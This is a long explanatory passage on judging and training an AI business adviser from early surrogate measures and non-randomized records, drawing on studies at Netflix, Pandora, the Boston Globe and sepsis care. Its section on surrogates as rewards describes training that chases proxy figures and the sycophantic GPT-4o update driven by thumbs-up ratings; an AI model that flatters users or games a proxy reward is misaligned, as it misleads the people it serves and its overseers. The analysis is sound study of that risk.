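That is 1.2 points lower than for firms told to wait, while the index still predicts a gain of 1.8. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. The advice improves the early measure, and firms with a better early measure do better, but the advice makes the late outcome worse.

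The index can also make the developer too confident. Survival is either 0 or 1 and depends on another 21 months of luck, whereas the index is either 0.80 or 0.50. In this example, the index's variance is about a tenth that of survival, so the estimate has a much smaller margin of error. Sigerson and colleagues report that practitioners see this as both an advantage and a risk, because the margin accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the assumptions are false. Following more firms for three months would make the estimate of +1.8 more precise but would not test those assumptions.

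If the developer drops the surrogacy assumption, it learns almost nothing about the effect. Athey and colleagues derive the full range of effects consistent with the data when the outcome can only be 0 or 1. In the loan example, if half the firms got each kind of advice, their formula allows any effect from −56 to +62 percentage points. To narrow that range, the developer has to rely mostly on an argument about how the advice works.

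Using more than one early measure can make that argument easier. Athey and colleagues give the example of an online ad. If past ads were informative, people who clicked on them often went on to buy, so clicks look like a good surrogate for purchases. But a clickbait ad gets clicks without creating any interest in the product. Also measuring the time people spend on the seller's site removes much of the error, because people who were tricked into clicking soon leave. The developer could similarly measure each firm's total debt as well as its cash, if the old records include enough indebted firms to show how debt affects survival.

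Several measures also help when each is a noisy reading of something that nobody observes directly, such as a firm's true financial health. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, work out a simple case with k early measures, each equal to the hidden state plus independent noise. The index recovers only a share of the true effect,

kσ² / (kσ² + ν²),

where σ² is the variance of the hidden state and ν² is the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, one measure recovers half of the effect, four recover 80% and nine recover 90%. In this simple case noise makes the index too cautious but can't reverse its sign. Lal and colleagues also find that it is better to keep all the measures and shrink their weights than to keep only those most correlated with the late outcome.

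### Tests against real late outcomes

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a program that helped welfare recipients in California find work. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned people in Riverside to the program or to a control group, then followed their employment for nine years. The program raised the employment rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that time. Athey and colleagues set the later results aside and tried to predict them, using records from three other places in California to learn the link between early and late employment.

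With six quarters of early data, the index predicted an effect of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gives 11.7 points, which is far too high because the effect was large at first and then faded. An index built on one quarter predicted only 1.1 points, with a standard error of 0.3. An analyst who stopped after one quarter would have had a precise estimate that was wrong by more than five points, and could have discovered the error only by waiting.

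Because Athey and colleagues had the full results, they could also test the conditions. Surrogacy clearly failed with three quarters of data or fewer, and looked acceptable with six. Comparability failed the statistical test even with six quarters, but only by about one point, which had little effect on the estimate. They suggest researchers build a public library of indices that have matched real long-run effects, so that a later job program could use the six-quarter index with some confidence. Producing an entry for loan advice would take at least two years.

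An experiment at the Boston Globe is a closer precedent for training an adviser, because researchers used early data to learn a policy. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), Yang, Eckles and colleagues studied which digital subscribers should get a discount. In August 2018 the newspaper cut the price from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks for 806 subscribers, chosen at random but with higher odds for those who seemed likely to cancel. The researchers used six months of payments and reading habits to predict each subscriber's later revenue, then trained a rule to choose subscribers who would bring in more revenue with the discount than without it.

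After 18 months, Yang and colleagues trained a second discount rule on the revenue that subscribers had brought in. The rule based on predicted 18-month revenue earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than the rule based on the real figures, with a 95% confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two rules made the same choice for 72% of subscribers. Rules trained on early revenue alone, without the prediction step, did not detectably beat giving nobody a discount. The newspaper used predicted three-year revenue to assign the discounts it offered. Yang and colleagues estimate that two rounds of these discounts gained $4–5 million over three years, but that estimate depends on the index's predictions.

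An index built on one month of data also failed to beat giving nobody a discount. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the discount lasted eight weeks, so after one month nobody had yet faced the return to full price. A loan adviser judged on three-month cash would have the same problem if repayments started in month six. The developer should therefore set the date of its early measure by when the costs of the advice begin to show, even if that means waiting nine months instead of three.

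Yang and colleagues also point out that choosing well requires less than measuring well. The index only has to get the direction right for each kind of subscriber:

sign(predicted effect | X) = sign(true effect | X).

If an index predicted a six-point gain from a loan that adds only two, the advice would still be right. But because the true effect is so small, a modest error in the other direction would reverse the advice, as it would in a simulator. Surrogates are safest when the options differ a lot, but the developer needs them least in those cases.

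### What online platforms have found

Online platforms have the most experience with early measures. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 200 tests of Netflix's personalization algorithms, which compared 1,098 versions with control groups. They predicted each version's average daily result over 63 days from the same daily measure over the first 14 days. The prediction and the actual 63-day result led to the same verdict (clearly better, clearly worse or no clear difference) about 95% of the time.

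This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the comparisons showed no clear difference at 63 days, so a method that always answered "no clear difference" would have been right that often. The figures for launches are more informative. Launching arms based on the index would have had a precision of 79%, meaning that 79% of the launched arms were also clearly better at 63 days. Recall would have been 65%, so about a third of the arms that were clearly better at 63 days would have been missed, but no arm that was clearly worse at 63 days would have been launched.

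Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix could make up for the missed changes by running about 53% more tests, since 1/0.65 is about 1.54. Netflix could run up to four times as many two-week tests as two-month tests in the same time. Shorter tests would therefore benefit a company with plenty of ideas to try, as long as the gains from different changes add up. The comparison was fairly easy, though, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so part of the late outcome was already known when the prediction was made.

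Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop of 26 experts, most of whom thought that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run. They suspected that the published literature exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. Microsoft has reported that it could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

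The experts also found that the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the outcome itself, is often hard to improve on. They distrusted elaborate indices partly because managers want to know why a prediction rose before they act on it. The loan adviser's developer would also want to know whether a rise came from sales or from the loan, because the two mean quite different things. But an early reading of survival isn't useful, because nearly all firms are still open after three months whichever advice they got.

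The experts' verdict on reversals also warrants caution. Teams usually stop an experiment early if its effect is very large, good or bad, so long-running experiments are not typical. The experts mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the late outcome, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. Sigerson and colleagues themselves say that systematic public evidence on how effects change over time is still scarce.

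### Where reversals happen

The experts named three areas in which reversals are more common: changes to content quality, games that push players hard to spend money, and pricing. Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer of the rules that demote low-quality posts. Dropping the rules against clickbait and "ad farms" made the most difference. After one month these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

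YouTube saw the opposite. It lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", and after three weeks people were watching 0.5% less. By three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group. Similarly, when Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year.

An experiment at Bing suggests how such reversals happen. When Microsoft deliberately made the search results worse, people had to rephrase their queries to finish the same task. They gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. Anyone who took the extra queries as a sign of interest would have kept the worse results.

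These exceptions are more worrying for an AI adviser than their rarity suggests. Many platform experiments adjust a layout or the timing of a message, and their early effects usually last. Training an adviser changes the quality of what it tells people, and the experts expect early effects to be less reliable for that kind of change. Bad business advice can also stay attractive for longer than clickbait, because an owner may take a year to discover that her loan was a mistake, while a reader recognizes a misleading headline within seconds.

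### Hidden causes that early and late outcomes share

An index can fail even if the advice affects survival only through cash. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a streaming service. People with a lot of free time watch more this month and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. The correlation between watching and staying is therefore stronger than the effect of watching on staying, so a feature that gets people to watch more will look better for the business than it is.

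For small firms, the hidden cause might be the owner's skill. Skilled owners tend to have healthy cash and also tend to survive, so the records could show survival rates of 80% and 50% even if cash made no difference. If the advice then gives some unskilled owners healthy cash, they still fail as often as before, and the predicted 1.8-point gain doesn't happen. Randomizing the advice doesn't prevent this because nobody randomized the cash. Among firms with healthy cash, those told to borrow now include more unskilled owners, so they survive less often than those told to wait, and surrogacy fails. Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, explain that Prentice's condition requires both that the early measures carry the whole effect and that the early and late outcomes share no hidden cause.

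Hidden causes can also give the estimated long-run effect the wrong sign. For example, the advice might greatly increase cash at firms that would have survived anyway and slightly reduce it at fragile firms. Average cash would then rise even though more firms closed.

One remedy is to learn the link from past experiments instead of ordinary records. A developer that has run 50 randomized comparisons of different kinds of advice can check whether the advice that raised cash the most also raised survival the most. Because the developer randomized the advice, owners' skill could produce that pattern only by chance. Most of the workshop's experts preferred surrogates learned this way. A long advertising experiment at the music service Pandora supports their preference, because several methods that used only ordinary records sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong.

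Chance can still mislead the developer, though. In any one experiment, the group told to borrow may happen to include a few more skilled owners, which makes both its cash and its survival rate look better. Statisticians call this correlated measurement error. Write s for the true effect of some advice on cash, βs for its true effect on survival, and e and u for the chance errors in the two estimates. If the developer plots the estimated effects on survival against the estimated effects on cash, the line through the points has a slope of

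(β Var(s) + Cov(e, u)) / (Var(s) + Var(e)).

Suppose that none of the 50 kinds of advice had any effect. Var(s) is then zero and the slope is Cov(e, u)/Var(e), which is 0.30 in the loan example. This equals the gap between 80% and 50% in the old records, so the developer's 50 experiments would only reproduce the confounded link. More experiments of the same size would not remove the error, but larger ones would reduce it.

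Experiment splitting removes it. The developer randomly divides the firms in each experiment into halves A and B, then estimates the effect on cash in one half and the effect on survival in the other. The advice has the same true effect in both halves, but a lucky draw of skilled owners in half A has no bearing on half B. The version that Bibaut and colleagues set out in 2023 amounts to

slope = mean(cash effect in A × survival effect in B) / mean(cash effect in A × cash effect in B).

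The errors in the two halves are independent, so they average out of both products. This leaves β times the average of s², divided by the average of s², which is β. The method can also allow for effects that bypass cash, if some other early measure reflects them. Its main drawback is that it requires at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index, and Sigerson and colleagues report that few platforms have enough.

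*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) proposes a method for researchers who have no such collection of experiments. It uses two extra measurements that both reflect the hidden cause. In a job-training study, one could be a test score from before the program. The score reflects ability, and neither the program nor the person's first jobs can have changed it. The other could be a survey after the program about confidence in looking for work. It reflects motivation, but it shouldn't affect later earnings once we account for the person's early employment.

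The test and the survey are both poor measures of the hidden cause, ability and motivation, but their errors have different sources. The analyst can therefore use what the two measures have in common to estimate how much of the link between early jobs and later earnings comes from ability and motivation. After correcting the link for this, the analyst uses it to estimate the missing late outcomes in the experiment. For the two measures, the loan adviser's developer might use a bookkeeping test that owners take before receiving advice and a survey of their plans three months later.

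Hung and Chen applied the method to Job Corps, a US training program, and their estimates were close to the experiment's actual results in cases where the ordinary index was biased. But the method would not have prevented the paradox of the borrowed cash. It relies on the assumption that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early measures, and researchers can't check this because no dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

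### Using a surrogate as a reward

The developer can train on the index by replacing survival with it in the policy-gradient estimates. Each firm told to borrow then contributes 0.80/p or 0.50/p after three months, instead of 1/p or 0 after two years, where p is the probability of giving that advice.

This works better for a single recommendation than for an adviser as a whole. The effects of one loan may well show up in the next few months' accounts. But if the owner keeps consulting the adviser, its advice will keep affecting her firm after the three-month reading, and no early measure can capture those later effects. Sigerson and colleagues list the same problem for any permanent change to an online service.

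A more serious difficulty is that training favors whatever makes the three-month figures look good, which would also be a problem for a judge who waits for those figures. A firm can have healthy cash after three months because it sold more, but also because it stopped paying its suppliers, sold its delivery van, canceled its insurance or took out a loan. Healthy cash predicted survival in the old records because most of those firms had earned it. An adviser rewarded for cash would move towards whichever advice raised cash most reliably. Once its clients followed that advice, healthy cash would no longer predict survival in the same way, so comparability, in the sense used above, would fail.

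One of the workshop's experts described an example of this that doesn't involve AI. In past experiments, people who were active on day 7 tended to be active on day 60, so a team might try to raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. The day-7 figure would go up, but the notifications would not give anyone a better reason to stay.

The index's error grows as the adviser raises the share of firms with healthy cash. Suppose that under the new advice, healthy cash adds only 10 points to a firm's chance of survival, instead of the 30 in the old records. Raising the share of healthy firms from 60% to 66% then adds 0.6 points of survival where the index predicts 1.8, an error of 1.2 points. Raising the share to 90% adds 3 points where the index predicts 9, an error of 6. In Athey and colleagues' formula for failures of comparability, the bias likewise stays small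 as long as the treatment barely moves the early measures. Most A/B tests move them very little, but training is designed to move them as far as possible, so a surrogate's good record in A/B tests is weak evidence that it will stay accurate when used as a reward.

One example from a widely used AI system is the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which came from an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-up is a surrogate for having helped someone, and OpenAI still considers it useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The model's main reward signal had previously limited flattery. OpenAI believes that the update's changes, including the new reward, together weakened that signal's influence, although each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

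OpenAI's checks before the launch had a related weakness. Its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model on similar data. If training had made the model better at winning approval but no more helpful, a test that counted approval would still have shown an improvement. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went ahead because of its other test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

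The episode shows how quickly ratings can diverge from a company's own judgment of what is good for users. It is not a measured reversal like Facebook's, because OpenAI published no figures on what happened to users in the long run. In its first response, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. A longer horizon should help, but satisfaction is still a surrogate. The company also decided to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the A/B tests look good, a safeguard that doesn't depend on ratings.

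The developer of a loan adviser could take similar precautions. It could leave some early measures, such as unpaid supplier bills, out of the reward and use them only to check the adviser. It could stop training when the adviser's clients no longer resemble the firms in the old records. It could also keep randomizing some of the advice, as The Boston Globe did in its second round of offers. Yang and colleagues found some evidence there that subscribers' responses had changed in less than a year, so they based the next rule on the newer data alone.

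These precautions don't show whether the index still predicts survival. The workshop's experts agreed that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments, and that even a few are very valuable. The developer would therefore have to follow some randomly advised firms for the full two years while it trained on three-month results. If one of those firms closed in month 20, its record would improve the prediction for later firms whose accounts looked the same in month three.

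## Whether records without randomization give the wrong answer

Randomized comparisons are slow, and they give some owners advice that turns out to be worse. A developer whose adviser is already in use will be tempted to learn instead from its ordinary records, which might cover hundreds of thousands of firms. The risk that these records give the wrong answer is easiest to see when the advice makes no difference.

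Suppose half the firms are strong and half are weak. Whatever the adviser tells them, 83% of the strong firms survive for two years, and so do 53% of the weak ones. The adviser tells 80% of the strong firms to borrow, but only 20% of the weak ones. The survival rates in the records are then

- told to borrow: 0.8 × 83% + 0.2 × 53% = 77%
- told to wait: 0.2 × 83% + 0.8 × 53% = 59%.

In the records, advice to borrow appears to save 18 of every 100 firms, although it saves none. If the advice instead lowered each firm's chance of survival by ten percentage points, firms that received it would still show a higher survival rate than firms that did not, 67% to 59%.

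The error is easy to remove if the records show which firms are strong. Among strong firms 83% survive whichever advice they get, and among weak firms 53% do, so the difference within each group is zero. If the records don't show strength, adding more records makes the 18-point figure more precise without correcting it.

Adjusting for a rough measure of strength removes only part of the gap. Suppose the records include a credit rating, that 80% of strong firms and 20% of weak ones are rated good, and that the rating's errors are unrelated to the advice. Comparing only firms with the same rating still leaves a gap of about 13 points, because within each rating the firms told to borrow are more likely to be strong.

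### When earlier advice shapes later advice

An adviser that works with a firm for two years also reacts to how the firm is doing. *Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020) describes a simple case in which a company advertises more whenever sales fall below target. Sales depend partly on luck, so a bad month is usually followed by a better one even without more ads, but the company credits the whole recovery to the ads. Suppose one unit of advertising adds one unit of sales, the company switches between no advertising and one unit, and luck typically moves sales by one unit. If the company compares the months before and after each increase, it will estimate an effect of about 1.8 units. An adviser that recommends loans after bad quarters would get undeserved credit in the same way.

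Attribution gets harder when the firm's condition is a result of earlier advice. Suppose the adviser tells each firm to borrow or wait, choosing at random, and advises it again a year later. By then, 60% of the firms told to borrow have healthy cash, compared with 40% of those told to wait. The adviser looks at the cash and tells 80% of the healthy firms to borrow, but only 20% of the others. This second piece of advice has no effect on survival, so 80% of the firms with healthy cash survive and 50% of the others do, whatever they were told the second time.

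The true survival rate is 68% for firms told to borrow twice (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%) and 62% for firms told to wait twice, a difference of six points. The usual analyses both miss it:

| | Borrow twice | Wait twice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 68% | 62% | 6 points |
| Simple count | 75.7% | 54.3% | 21.4 points |
| Firms with healthy cash only | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Firms with low cash only | 50% | 50% | 0 |

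The simple count is too high because cash influenced the second piece of advice. Comparing firms with the same cash removes that confounding, but it also leaves out the benefit of the first piece of advice, which worked by improving cash. Adjusting for cash can even make good advice look harmful. A firm that is short of cash despite a loan probably has a less able owner than a firm that is short of cash without one, so the comparison would attribute the effects of the owner's lower ability to the loan. Hidden causes make surrogates misleading in much the same way.

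James Robins, an epidemiologist, began publishing solutions to this problem in the 1980s. Robins was studying workplaces, where people who fall ill tend to leave, so the workers with the longest exposure to something harmful can look the healthiest. The resulting techniques, called g-methods, handle each step in the order in which it happened. The best known is the g-formula. For first advice a and second advice b, it gives

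P(survival if told a, then b) = Σ P(cash | a) × P(survival | a, cash, b),

where the sum runs over healthy and low cash. The formula takes the mix of cash that the first advice produces, and applies to each part of that mix the survival rate of firms that went on to receive b. For borrowing twice this is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%, and for waiting twice it is 62%. The analyst gets both right without having randomized the second piece of advice.

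Another g-method weights firms by the inverse of their propensities, as in randomized deployment, but the analyst usually has to estimate the propensities from the records. Among firms told to borrow twice, 86% have healthy cash. Counting each firm with healthy cash 1/0.8 times and each of the others 1/0.2 times brings the healthy share back to 60%. In a third method, g-estimation, the analyst tries different sizes for the effect of a piece of advice, subtracts each from the outcomes, and keeps the size at which the remainder no longer depends on the advice among firms with the same history.

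All three need overlap, and they need records of everything that influenced both the advice and the outcome at every step. In the opening example they would have failed, like a simple comparison, because strength was missing from the records. Long sequences are harder because the analyst has to model each step, and mistakes in one model carry over into the rest.

### The Pandora experiment

Researchers can measure how wrong an estimate from ordinary records is by comparing it with the result of an experiment. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) made this comparison at the music service Pandora in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. From June 2014 to April 2016, nine randomly chosen groups, each with 1% of listeners, were assigned three, four or six advertising breaks an hour, with an average of one, one and a half or two ads per break. Another 10% kept the usual schedule.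 Because advertisers didn't fill every slot and the experiment covered only the mobile app, the groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour. Almost 35 million people took part.

Each extra ad per hour cut listening in the final month by about 2.1%. The effect grew for over a year, and an experiment of a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three.

Goli and colleagues then tried to recover the same effects from the 18 million listeners on the usual schedule, whose ad load varied mainly with advertisers' demand and their own listening. The table gives the estimated effect of one more ad per hour:

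| Method | Hours listened | Days active |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized groups | −2.1% | −1.9% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| Adjusted for age, zip code and past listening | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand by city and age | −11.5% | −8.9% |
| Same listeners, before and after | −6.6% | −2.4% |

The last row covers only people who were already listening in May 2014. For them, the experiment gave −2.3% and −2.1%, so that method's estimate was close for days but almost three times too large for hours.

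A large sample did not prevent the error. The simple comparison estimated the effect on hours at −3.5%, with a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it was wrong by more than a point. Adjusting for more facts about each listener made the estimate worse, and someone with only the records could not have known this. Goli and colleagues suspect that much of the error came from limits on how often one person hears the same ad. People who listen all day use up the ads available to them, so heavy listening causes a low ad load, in addition to a low ad load causing heavier listening.

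The adjusted records gave the wrong direction for the effect of ads on subscriptions. In the experiment, each extra ad per hour raised the share of Pandora listeners who paid for the ad-free version by about 0.14 percentage points. The adjusted records showed a fall of the same size. Either result would have been easy to explain, since more ads might lead people to pay to avoid them or to stop using Pandora.

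*Close Enough?* (2022) made a broader comparison at Facebook, testing non-experimental methods against 663 randomized advertising experiments with a median of over seven million users per experiment. Goli and colleagues cite it as evidence that the two approaches often give substantially different answers. Facebook's records are detailed, but they typically leave out the auction data that determine who sees an ad. Software made the choices at both companies, so automating a decision does not by itself ensure that its records give the right answer.

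### Learning to treat sepsis from records

The best-known attempt to train a policy on late outcomes from ordinary records comes from medicine. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors treat the low blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose the doses. They trained their system, the AI Clinician, on about 17,000 intensive-care patients. Every four hours, it sorted each patient into one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

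The estimated value of the AI's policy was higher than that of the doctors' decisions. In a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses had matched the AI's. We would expect this if the AI were right, but also if doctors agreed with the AI mostly about patients who were easy to treat, while patients who were getting worse received ever larger doses and often died.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to an odd result in the original paper, where a policy of giving no drugs to anyone usually scored higher than the doctors over 500 runs. Very sick patients get the most drugs and die most often, so a method that doesn't fully account for how sick they are will tend to attribute their deaths to the drugs.

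The scoring made this worse because it weighted patients by how closely their treatment followed the policy under test. Patients the AI would have treated very differently barely affected its score. The doctors' score included patients who died despite good care, but the AI's score could largely exclude such patients if the AI disagreed with their doctors. The four-hour blocks could also hide why a drug was given. If a patient's blood pressure collapsed and a drug restored it within one block, the record could show a patient with normal pressure receiving a drug for low pressure.

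When Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system, their version recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. It was not an exact replication, because they used hourly data and a sicker group of patients. One patient is also only an illustration, and their objection to the scoring doesn't depend on this case.

Later work has not settled whether the AI Clinician's advice is good. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, an observational study of the system running in real time, was still registered as "not yet enrolling" in early 2026. The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, so the nearest randomized evidence comes from the ARISE FLUIDS trial. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock either to less fluid and earlier vasopressors or to more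 fluid and later vasopressors. The first group received about 1.1 liters less fluid in the first day. Both groups spent a median of 76 days alive and out of hospital over 90 days (95% confidence interval for the difference, −2.7 to 2.7 days). Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of the first group and 5.0% of the second.

The trial is evidence against a large benefit from shifting every patient's dose in the direction the AI recommended. It didn't test the claim about the AI, which was that it could choose the right dose for each patient. Choosing doses individually could still help some patients even if shifting everyone's dose has no effect on average.

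Specialists have become more cautious about the records. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, notes that these systems assume no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true", since a doctor's overall impression of a patient may never enter the record. *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026) adds that earlier decisions shape the recorded outcomes. If doctors stop aggressive treatment because they expect a patient to die, the death seems to confirm their forecast. The paper also notes that the doctors in such cases may be right.

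### What complete logs can fix

An AI adviser's saved context contains everything about the firm that influenced the advice, so in the opening example the log would include whatever revealed a firm's strength. An AI can therefore be designed to satisfy the assumption that is rarely true of doctors, which is a much better starting point than Pandora or the hospitals had.

If the developer reduced a firm's file to its size, age and industry, it would lose much of what the adviser responded to, and comparing firms on those three facts could be as misleading as comparing listeners by age and zip code. The developer can avoid this problem by using the adviser's own propensities where it can recover them, but only for firms that could have received either kind of advice.

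Even a fixed rule can sometimes supply a comparison. If the adviser recommends borrowing whenever it puts the chance of repayment above 60%, firms at 59% and 61% are nearly alike but get opposite advice. Comparing their outcomes shows the effect of the advice only for firms near the threshold. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) describes a casino that had sent customers promotions based on how they gambled. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could estimate customers' responses without bias, and a field experiment then showed that targeting based on these estimates earned more than the alternatives.

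Events outside the developer's control may also change the advice for reasons unrelated to the firms. If a new model replaced the old one on a Tuesday, the firms that asked on Monday were probably much like those that asked on Wednesday. Researchers have studied television advertising similarly, by comparing visits to a brand's website in the two minutes before and after an ad. Such a short window rules out most other explanations, but two-year survival can't be measured in one. Comparing the Monday and Wednesday firms would still show the effect of the change in advice, provided the two groups kept receiving different advice or the first piece of advice mattered most.

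Natural experiments can also rely on variation that isn't as good as random. Goli and colleagues' estimate of −11.5%, the worst in their table, came from one. Advertisers pay more to reach some age groups in some cities, which changes how many ads people hear, and a statistical test showed that this link was very strong. But the same age groups probably had different listening habits in different cities, which that test can't detect.

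A biased estimate may still lead to the right decision. All of Pandora's estimates for listening had the correct sign, and Sigerson and colleagues report that at two companies, launch decisions based on confounded records largely agree with the long-run results. With loan advice, though, a bias of 18 points could easily hide a true effect of two points.

### Users who ignore advice, leave or never report back

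A complete log contains what the adviser said, but not whether the owner followed the advice. Suppose the adviser randomly tells owners to borrow or to wait, and 60% of those told to borrow take out a loan, compared with 20% of those told to wait. Being told to borrow rather than wait then changes what 40% of owners do. If it raises survival by two percentage points across all owners, the loans raised survival by 2/0.4, or five points, among the owners whose decisions it changed. This calculation assumes that the advice affects survival only through the loan and that nobody borrows because the adviser said to wait.

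The developer can train the adviser on the two-point effect without knowing who followed the advice. But that effect depends on how much owners trust the adviser. If they come to trust it more, the same advice will have a larger effect, whether good or bad. People may also take only part of a recommendation. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to the AI Clinician, includes negotiation as one possible response.

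Comparing people who followed advice with people who didn't is confounded, even if the log is perfect. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a system that warns hospital staff about possible sepsis. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower where staff acted on a warning within three hours than where nobody addressed it. The review attributes the difference to the quick response, but nobody randomized which patients got one. Staff may have been slower with patients whose symptoms were confusing, or on nights when the ward was short of nurses, and those patients might have done worse even with a quick response.

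Some users stop using the system. At Pandora, about 40% of the fall in listening came from people who no longer listened at all in the final month. An analyst who looked only at active listeners would have missed that part. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments have a similar bias towards very active users and can miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test. A small firm might leave an adviser because it is doing well and no longer needs help, or because it has closed. The log looks the same in both cases, even though they have opposite implications for the advice.

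Outcomes can also be missing because nobody reports them. Suppose 68% of firms survive whether they are told to wait or to borrow, and every survivor answers the developer's survey. Half of the failed firms told to wait also answer, but only a quarter of the failed firms told to borrow do, perhaps because their owners are dealing with creditors. Among firms that answer, survival is 81% after advice to wait and 89% after advice to borrow. This gap of more than eight points comes entirely from the difference in how often failed firms answer.

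G-methods can treat leaving as one more step in a firm's history, so that each firm that stays also counts for similar firms that left. This works if the records include the reasons firms leave, which the developer can't confirm without finding some of the firms that left. Without any assumption about the missing firms, losing even 5% of each group leaves a range of ten percentage points for the effect. The estimate is highest if all the missing firms that borrowed survived and all the missing firms that waited failed, and lowest if the reverse happened.

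It is safer to find outcomes in a way that doesn't depend on the owner replying. Public registers record many company closures, so firm survival is easier to follow than most of what an AI adviser might affect. But registers miss many informal businesses and rarely show when an owner drained her savings to keep the firm open. They would include the bakery across the road that lost its customers to a client's new van, but the developer would have to think to look for it.

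## How many outcomes and how much time would be needed

Suppose the developer assigns the advice at random and learns what happened to every firm. It still has to follow enough firms to tell a two-point difference in survival from chance. Medical researchers do this calculation before they enroll anyone, and Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, set out the standard version. Slightly simplified, the number of firms needed in each group is

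n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p)/δ².

δ is the difference the developer wants to detect, 0.02, and p is the typical survival rate, 0.69. The term p(1 − p) is the variance of survival, which reflects how much firms' survival differs for reasons other than the advice. The 2 accounts for chance affecting both groups. The 1.96 limits the false alarm rate to 5%, which is the chance of seeing an apparent effect if the advice made no difference. The 0.84 gives the study a statistical power of 80%, which is its chance of detecting an effect that is really there.

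The answer is about 8,400 firms per group. Because the formula divides by the square of δ, halving the effect quadruples the number:

| Difference in survival | Firms needed per group |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 8,400 |
| 0.4 points | 210,000 |
| 0.1 points | 3.4 million |
| 0.002 points | 8.4 billion |

The gap shrinks to 0.4 points if the developer only adds a line to the adviser's instructions, changing the advice for a fifth of the firms. The last row applies if the two points come from 1,000 equally important decisions that the adviser makes while working with a firm. To measure the effect of one of those decisions, the developer would need about twice as many firms as there are people on Earth.

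Even the two-point effect is small, at 0.043 standard deviations. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives 0.2 as an example of a small effect, and detecting an effect of that size takes about 393 people per group.

### Studies that are too small

With only 500 firms per group, the power falls to about 10%. The observed difference would have to exceed 5.7 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true effect almost threefold.

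Many such results would also be false. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, describe a published test in which a new web page seemed to raise sales by 337%. The test had 82 visitors in one group and 75 in the other, and its power to detect a realistic improvement was about 3%. They calculate that the result had a 63% chance of being false, even if a third of the ideas that companies test really work. If one in ten kinds of loan advice really helps, then by the same formula about 22% of the apparent successes would be false at 80% power, and about 69% at 10% power.

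Training doesn't need this much certainty, though. If the developer has no other reason to prefer one of two kinds of advice, it can pick the one that did better. With 1,000 firms in total, it would pick correctly about 75% of the time, and with 3,000 firms about 88%. The developer can also adjust the model in small steps and correct mistakes as more outcomes arrive. But even with this lower standard, the number of firms needed rises just as steeply as the effect shrinks. Being right 75% of the time takes 400,000 firms if the difference is 0.1 points, and a billion if it is 0.002.

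### Many decisions, one set of firms

A developer can use the same firms to study many questions. It could toss one coin to decide whether an owner hears "borrow" or "wait", another for "hire" or "don't hire", and a third for "raise prices" or "keep them". Medical researchers call this a factorial trial. As *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* explains, they usually calculate the power for each treatment separately, averaging over the others.

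This reduces recruitment, but each question still requires 8,400 firms per group. Each firm supplies only one outcome, however many coins the developer tosses, and the variance of that outcome is still about 0.21. The effects of hiring and pricing are part of the noise in estimating the effect of borrowing.

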